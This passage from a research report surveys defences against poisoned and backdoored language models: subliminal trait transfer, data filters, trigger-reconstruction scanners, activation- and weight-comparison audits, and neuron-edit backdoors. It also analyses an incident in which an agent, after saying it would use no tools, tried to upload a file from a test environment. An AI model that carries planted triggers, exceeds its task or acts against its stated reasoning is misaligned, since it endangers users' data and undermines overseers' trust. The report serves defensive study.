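The defence reduces answer quality. An unpoisoned Qwen3-8B answered 90.4 percent of test instructions correctly, while the defended models answered between 76.6 and 88.9 percent correctly. A developer whose data was already clean might see a similar drop with no benefit.

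The defence also depends on settings that a developer would have no obvious way to check. On a smaller Qwen3 model, two or four defensive triggers nearly eliminated the rudeness backdoor. With six, the attack success rate was between 39 and 97 percent, and three of the four attacks worked better than with no defence. Kim and Lee suggest that too many triggers teach the model to react to anything unusual. Replacing the random words with normal sentences also made the defence fail against several triggers.

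The evidence for the underlying idea is mixed. Attack triggers and defensive triggers changed the model's internal activity in partly similar ways, with far more overlap than chance would produce. But when Kim and Lee replaced the attacker's rare string with a harmless meaningless one, the overlap was about as large, so some of it may be a response to any strange string. They did not test backdoors planted with only a few hundred examples, which might leave a weaker pattern to merge with. There is also no reason to expect the method to remove a planted bias, because such a bias has no trigger.

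### Subliminal learning

Every method that reads or rewrites text relies on the harm being in the text's meaning. The main evidence that harm is not always there is subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from seemingly unrelated output.

In the original 2025 experiment, Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed anything that was not a number and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the student then named the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before.

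A theorem by Cloud and colleagues explains part of this. Suppose the student has weights θ and the teacher has slightly different weights, θ + δ. If J describes how outputs change with the weights, their outputs differ by about Jδ. One small step of training the student to match the teacher, with squared error as the loss, changes its weights by Δθ = ηJᵀJδ, and therefore

δ · Δθ = η ‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

The student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the text is about. It moves towards every part of δ that affects these outputs, including parts that also produce the love of owls. The argument requires both models to start from nearly the same weights, and in the original work the preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

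Even between copies of one model, the effect is often fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. At a LoRA rank (the r described earlier) of 32, the student named the wolf in 50.4 percent of answers, up from 8.9 percent before training. There was little or no effect at rank 2 or 512, and none when they trained all the weights. The rate also fell to 12.9 percent when they removed the standard opening instruction that the student had seen in training. These experiments used simple preferences in small open models, so they don't establish that full fine-tuning is always safe.

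More complex traits can also pass through seemingly unrelated data. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name. A student trained on its number sequences, which contained no names and no French, answered in French on 23.5 percent of prompts with a female name and on none with a male name. This student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which someone who only contributes text can't supply. Training on text alone took 4.5 million sequences instead of 90,000. Letter counting needed far less data. A student trained on 11,000 ordinary answers from a teacher that was good at counting letters improved at it from 27.3 to as much as 59.8 percent.

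### Filtering against it

Checking meaning more strictly doesn't solve the problem. In an experiment by Gisler and colleagues, a teacher model with a preference for dolphins paraphrased sentences about unrelated subjects, and only paraphrases that another model rated as almost perfectly faithful were kept. After training on them, the student model's preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 points more than it did with a neutral teacher. It rose by 18.1 points even when every sentence criticised dolphins. The effect was smaller or absent for some other animals. The result also shows a risk in rewriting training examples as a defence, because one model then writes every example and might pass its own traits to the student.

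Reinforcement learning offers even less to filter. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found that a judging model can pass a trait to a student through its scores alone, while the student trains only on text it wrote itself. They did not detect the effect when the judge was built on a different model from the student.

Gisler and colleagues suggest testing the model that generated the data, which a developer can do if source records identify it. Draganov and colleagues found a related effect that crosses between model families, so using a generator from a different family may not be enough protection. They trained GPT-4.1 and other models on ordinary-looking answers that Google's Gemma 3 had written under instructions to favour a particular person, country or religion. The trained models often named that target as their favourite.

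The table covers four targets and two versions of GPT-4.1. The success rates are simple averages of the eight results.

| Defence | Poisoned examples flagged | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random removal of a tenth of the data | 10% | 58% |
| Word counts, tuned to this attack | 4–5% | 60% |
| Model judge, not told of the attack | 0–1% | 57% |
| Model judge, told exactly how the attack works | 1–6% | 51% |
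| Paraphrasing every answer with another model | Not applicable | 36% |

Draganov and colleagues call even the best of these reductions marginal, which understates the effect of paraphrasing. It cut the success rate by more than half in four of the eight cases, though in one the rate rose from 36 to 52 percent. Each figure is based on 50 questions, so individual results are imprecise. Methods that search for outliers also failed, but every example in the datasets was poisoned, so there was no clean majority for outliers to stand out from.

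That also limits who could use the attack. In a separate test, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000, so the attack's success here depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. This fits the earlier expectation that clean data weakens a planted bias more than a backdoor. A contractor who supplies a whole dataset could plant a preference, but someone who slips in 250 examples probably could not.

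A developer who suspects a hidden trait usually can't name it. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, propose a method that doesn't require this. They fine-tune the same base model separately on several datasets from one teacher and record how the weights change each time. Skills should vary with the task, while a trait of the teacher should appear in every dataset to about the same degree. They estimate its direction as

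u ∝ S⁻¹ Δ̄

where Δ̄ is the average weight change and S measures how much the changes vary between datasets. In one dimension, this divides the average by the variance. A trait with an average of 1 and a variance of 0.01 scores 100, while a skill with an average of 5 and a variance of 4 scores 1.25.

The developer can then exaggerate that direction, read what the model writes to identify the trait, and remove it. This worked for animal preferences in Qwen2.5-7B, with almost no loss of skill. The calculation always returns some direction, even if the teacher has no hidden trait, so a person has to interpret the result. The method also needs several varied datasets from the same teacher, which a firm that bought only one would not have.

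### Attackers who know the defence

Draganov and colleagues designed their attack to get past data filters, so their test is the closest of these to facing an informed attacker. Word counts and model judges failed against it even though the defenders knew the attack in detail, and paraphrasing helped only partly.

The two defences with the best headline results have not been tested against attacks designed to evade them. Halloran and Bhatt used existing attacks that had not been adapted to survive rewriting. Kim and Lee also used known kinds of trigger, and leave more sophisticated triggers and several simultaneous attackers to future work. Paulo et al. and Kowal et al. tested attribution and persona scores on faulty datasets that were not designed to mislead those scores, and Egan et al. tested their method on animal preferences planted with a plain instruction.

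There is some reason to expect these defences to do worse against an attacker who knows how they work. Draganov and colleagues cite 2022 work in which Koh and colleagues defeated data filters on simple classification tasks. An outsider may not know which defence a particular developer uses, but all of these methods are public, and an attacker can test examples against them before submitting any.

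## Testing a model that may already be poisoned

A firm that downloads a finished model has to test the model itself, because it has only the weights and cannot filter the training data. A developer who did filter the data also has to test the model, because a filter that missed a few dozen poisoned examples may have let in a backdoor without the developer knowing.

### Why ordinary testing misses a backdoor

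A standard evaluation scores a model's answers to a fixed set of questions, so it can expose a backdoor only if one of the questions contains the trigger. Suppose the trigger is a sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, and a tester tries a million prompts of 200 random tokens each. The trigger could start at 198 places in each prompt, so the chance that it appears in any of them is about

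1,000,000 × 198 ÷ 100,000³ ≈ 0.0000002

or one in five million. Real questions would do no better if the attacker chose a string that people never write.

A tester is more likely to come across a trigger that is a topic. If one ordinary prompt in 10,000 touches on the topic, a test with 1,000 prompts has about a 10 percent chance of including one. Raising that chance to 95 percent takes about 30,000 prompts, and someone would still have to notice an odd answer among them.

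### Reconstructing the trigger

In February 2026, Microsoft described a scanner for open-weight models that tries to recover the trigger from the model. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples especially well. When given only the formatting markers from its chat template, a backdoored model often writes out fragments of those examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects this text and picks out suspicious strings.

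It then measures how the model reacts to each string. A real trigger draws the model's attention almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and it makes the output much more predictable. For example, a poem about joy could reasonably start with many different words, but a backdoor that always produces the same sentence leaves only one possible first word.

The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger. Microsoft found that partial or corrupted triggers often work too, and that in some models a single token is enough. In the example above, about 0.6 percent of random prompts would contain at least one of the three tokens, so a set of 1,000 would almost certainly include such a prompt. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger could also set off the backdoors it studied. But an attacker can make a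 trigger more precise with contrast examples, as Souly and colleagues did.

Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports that it was effective, with few false alarms. It works best when the trigger always leads to the same response, so a backdoor that produces many kinds of insecure code is harder to find.

In an outside test, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026, *Localize-and-Detect*) ran the scanner on four models with triggers, and it found the backdoor in two. It flagged none of 18 models with a planted bias, because it searches for a trigger and these models had none. Fragments of the planted content did appear in the text it extracted from all 18, which might have made someone reading that text suspicious.

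*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark of detection methods, found that some can flag poisoned models but none reliably reveals the backdoor. The trigger can be hard to find even when the planted behaviour is known. Qin, Hua and colleagues started from the behaviour and tried to work out which situation, such as a particular year, would set it off. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

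### Comparing the model with another one

Anything planted during fine-tuning is part of the difference between the fine-tuned model and the model it started from. Most of that difference is harmless, so the tester has to separate the planted part from the rest.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, do this by training a trusted public model to imitate the suspect one. They fine-tune it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its internal activity closely matches the suspect's. Those prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the imitation learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. They then score new prompts by how much the two models disagree:

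s(x) = Σ_l [1 − cos(h_l(x), h′_l(x))]

Here h_l and h′_l are the two models' activations at layer l, and a score of zero means these activations point in the same direction at every layer. The trusted model doesn't have to be the one the suspect was fine-tuned from, which helps when a supplier won't name the base model.

Prompts close to the trigger in meaning also score highly. One test model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. If prompts about Hogwarts ranked near the top, a tester would have good reason to try other prompts about Harry Potter.

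The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts for each suspect model and measured how near the top the relevant groups came. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the eight backdoored models scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for random orderings. A reconstruction of a sleeper agent with a fixed string as its trigger scored lowest, perhaps because such a string has few related topics. These results may be somewhat optimistic, since the researchers manually added a few groups related to the triggers. They argue that any large collection of prompts would contain similar ones.

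They also tested an attacker who trains the suspect model to resemble the trusted one internally. This attacker couldn't hide the backdoor without weakening it, but didn't try to disguise the model's activity on the trigger. *can we find whether models have been backdoored* describes backdoors designed to disguise that activity, which would be a harder test.

Other methods compare the weights or individual neurons. *Watch the Weights* (2025) examines the weights because substitute training data may contain nothing like the trigger, however much the tester collects. It flagged almost every clean task in Boisvert and colleagues' tests. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that comparing each neuron with its counterpart in the base model helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in deliberately altered models.

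If the base model already contains the backdoor, comparing it with the fine-tuned model may not reveal the backdoor. A firm that wants to check its base model needs a separate model that it trusts.

### Finding a biased task

Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, who also worked on the PoisonForge benchmark, designed *Localize-and-Detect* for the kind of poisoning that benchmark covers, where a model inserts the attacker's content whenever it performs a certain task. The auditor knows neither the task nor the content, but can query both the fine-tuned model and its base model.

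The first step looks for tasks on which the two models differ most. For each of 141 candidate tasks, the base model continues up to 30 prompts, and both models then read the same text. At each position, the auditor compares their probabilities for the next token, p and q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = (p + q) / 2

KL(p ‖ m) is the sum of p · log(p/m) over all tokens. It is zero when the models agree and grows as they disagree more. The auditor averages it for each task and keeps the three tasks with the highest averages. The auditor needs only the probabilities of the five most likely tokens, so this method can work through an interface that hides the weights.

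In the second step, each model writes 90 responses per task. The software looks for phrases of up to six words that recur in the fine-tuned model's responses but never appear in the base model's. It flags the model if one such phrase occurs in at least 60 percent of responses. For example, one poisoned model mentioned Guatemala in 87 percent of its poems, and the software returned "guatemala" as its main candidate.

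Sun and colleagues tested this on 216 poisoned models, each trained on 1,000 clean examples from 20 tasks and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned examples of another task.

| Result | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned models tested | 108 | 108 |
| Poisoned task among the top three | 73 | 81 |
| Content detected when the auditor knew the task | 64 | 68 |
| Whole method named the right task | 56 | 61 |
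| Clean models wrongly flagged | 0 of 8 | 1 of 9 |

Most of the missed models had weak biases. In 53 of the Llama models, the planted content appeared in at least 60 percent of responses on the poisoned task, and the method identified the right task in 45 of them. This partly follows from the design, because the same 60 percent threshold defines both a successful attack and a detection.

Testing more tasks can make the audit less accurate. When the researchers ran the second step on all 141 tasks, it flagged 21 of 30 clean models and identified the right task for only 16 of the 108 poisoned Llama models. Ordinary fine-tuning also introduces new phrases, and the more tasks are checked, the more likely one of these phrases is to cross the threshold. With three tasks, the method flagged one of the 30 clean models, because "make sure" recurred in its summaries of dialogues. Generating the fine-tuned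 model's responses for three tasks took about seven minutes on one H100 chip.

The set-up favoured the auditor. The poisoned task was always on the list of candidates, and when the researchers removed it, the method passed 100 of the 108 Llama models as clean. The test prompts also used the same instructions as the training examples. With reworded instructions, the attacks became weaker and correct reports fell from 55 to 34. A developer who fine-tunes on many tasks would also need a longer shortlist. When the clean data covered 40 or 100 tasks instead of 20, the method named the right task for at most two of 12 models. Shortlisting ten tasks instead of three raised this to eight, but generating the responses took more than three times as much computation.

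The second step would miss many realistic biases. The brand in the earlier example, whose share of recommendations rose from 10 to 15 percent, would be far below the threshold, and the software would ignore it anyway because the base model already mentions it. An attacker can also vary the wording. One attack that rotated through five names for the same target succeeded more than 60 percent of the time without any one name reaching the threshold.

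The first step seems more widely useful. Sun and colleagues applied it to models poisoned with Yan and colleagues' method, which slants answers on a topic. The step ranked the targeted kind of request first among 14 groups for six of seven poisoned models and for none of eight clean ones.

Access to the models' internal activity did not help. Comparing each model's internal activity with the base model's put the poisoned task in the top three for 25 of the 108 Llama models, while using output probabilities did so for 73. A related method for spotting individual responses with planted content did little better than guessing.

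### Reading and steering internal activity

A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. It can be a direction v, like a persona vector, computed for instance as the difference between the average activity on two contrasting sets of prompts. The probe scores a prompt by v · a, where a is the activity on that prompt. Researchers at Anthropic previously found that probes built from general questions could predict when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, even though the questions did not contain its trigger.

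The same direction can also steer the model if software adds a multiple of it while the model is running, so that a becomes a + c · v. If v represented "about to misbehave", a negative c might switch off a backdoor that nobody had identified.

In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tested this in *Ghost Hunt* on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They had in mind people who download models modified to remove refusals, thousands of which are on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A direction built from Anthropic's six questions worked no better than random directions. No single setting disabled the backdoors throughout a family of models without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but a user suspicious of a downloaded model wouldn't know the trigger.

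Probes may still detect backdoors, because a signal can accompany a behaviour without causing it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found evidence of this in models that switch language after a trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain other features stopped the switch.

Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers. Someone who used only such a test might wrongly conclude that a steered model still worked properly.

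### Edits to a few neurons

Ordinary fine-tuning and poisoning through training data both change many weights slightly. Editing neurons directly can leave a much more concentrated trace. *Lazare, veni foras*, by Zeng, Severi and colleagues, explains how the Microsoft attack mentioned earlier works. The attacker picks neurons in a late layer that normally do almost nothing and rewrites them to respond to a trigger. Each edited neuron then pushes the model to write one token of the attacker's command.

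In an 8-billion-parameter agent, changing seven of more than 12,000 neurons in that layer was enough to produce the command in at least 98.8 percent of triggered cases. None of the untriggered test cases produced it. On a 27-billion-parameter model, the edit worked 51 percent of the time when fitted to 23 examples and 83.7 percent of the time with about 2,400. That model still performed much like the original on mathematics and command-line tests, so a buyer who relied on benchmarks would have missed the change.

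Detectors built by AI agents flagged 91.4 percent of the edited models without access to the original model, but they also wrongly flagged 9.7 percent of the unedited ones. If a site hosted 100,000 models and one in 1,000 had been edited, the detectors would correctly flag about 91 models and wrongly flag about 9,700. Fewer than 1 percent of the alarms would be real, compared with 4.5 percent for the model-based auditor that Lai and colleagues tested.

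A site could use the detectors for a first pass and then compare each flagged model with its declared base. For neuron i, the comparison might measure how far its weights moved:

d_i = ‖w_i − w_i,base‖

Fine-tuning should produce many small values, while an edit of this kind should produce a few very large ones. A model poisoned through its training data would probably pass this check, because its weights changed in the same broad way as any other fine-tuned model's.

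### The Qwen upload

A dispute in October 2026 shows that a suspicious act can be hard to interpret even with a detailed record of it. The AI company Cohere reported in *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* that one of Alibaba's new Qwen models had tried to send a file to cloud storage in Beijing. The model was running in a closed test environment, and just before the attempt it had written in its reasoning that it would use no tools.

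Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) reports that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next was supposed to write a rule for detecting malware, but instead listed the contents of a folder, checked which file-transfer tools were available and read the network settings. It then tried to upload a short test string, but the test environment had no outside connection. Cohere said that such behaviour occurred in fewer than one call in 100,000, and that the model wrote a normal rule when given the same prompt again.

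Cohere said it couldn't tell whether someone had intended the behaviour or it was left over from training. Researchers quoted in the press thought a training accident was more likely. Alibaba had not responded to two news outlets by the following day, according to KIberblick's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026). Constantin's *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (2026) quotes Nick Frosst of Cohere as saying that Qwen models "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting". This is a broad claim to base on one rare incident, and Cohere sells models that compete with Qwen.

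Three days later, the security company Check Point published a follow-up, *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), after replaying the incident 64 times. It gave the model the recorded command up to the destination and let the model finish it. According to Wes's analysis for a threat-intelligence newsletter, *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (2026), the model wrote 52 different host names, including invalid ones. A backdoor for stealing data should usually send it somewhere the attacker controls, so this result makes a fixed-destination backdoor less likely. It looks more as if the model was making up a plausible address.

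The replays all start after the model had decided to begin an upload, so they can't show why it did. Wes notes that Check Point acknowledges this. Studying that decision would require rerunning the whole task many times. If the behaviour occurs once in 100,000 calls, a tester needs about 300,000 calls for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, and far more to find out which part of the input makes it more likely.

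The normal answer on the second attempt is some evidence against a reliable trigger in the prompt. But it doesn't rule out a backdoor that only sometimes activates, or a trigger in something else the model read during the first run. To show that this was a backdoor, someone would need to find an input feature that consistently makes uploads more common, or poisoned examples in the training data. No one has found either so far.

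Wes concludes that the evidence points to an unsafe action but doesn't prove a backdoor, and recommends against giving the model broad freedom to act until someone investigates further. This seems reasonable, since even an accidental upload of a customer's file would be a data leak.

### What an owner can do after a positive finding

An owner should first check for a false alarm. To test a candidate trigger, the owner can run the same prompts with and without it. The owner can also search the fine-tuning data for a suspicious phrase, such as "make sure". If the phrase is common in legitimate examples, the model probably learned it from them.

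**Restricting use** is the quickest response, and it doesn't require knowing the cause. Zeng and colleagues advise keeping passwords, sensitive files and live systems out of an agent's reach unless it needs them, and logging its commands, file changes and network connections. For a task that needs no internet access, the owner can block uploads and check that the agent still does its job. Such limits do little against a planted bias, because the harm is in the text the model writes. The bank whose model favours one insurer would have to stop the model from answering questions about insurance.

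**Retraining from a clean version** is the most dependable repair when a clean version exists. An owner who knows the trigger can try it on the base model and each saved version to see where the behaviour first appeared. If the base model is clean, the owner can remove the suspect examples from the training data and fine-tune from that model again. Repeating the training with those examples still in the data would probably plant the backdoor again. If the base model reacts to the trigger, the owner needs a different base model.

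**Removing the behaviour from the existing model** is more attractive when retraining would be expensive. Edited neurons may be the easiest to fix, because they did almost nothing before the attack and the owner can restore their weights from a clean copy. Training against a known behaviour can also work quickly, as Souly and colleagues showed with the German backdoor. For unknown behaviours, *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes using internal mechanisms that different backdoors share.

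The behaviour may only appear to be gone. Shone and Dunlap examined methods for making models forget hazardous knowledge and found that most seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A suppressed backdoor can also return with further training, as one did in the sleeper agent replication. An owner who repairs a model this way should keep the restrictions in place and test it with the trigger again after any further fine-tuning.
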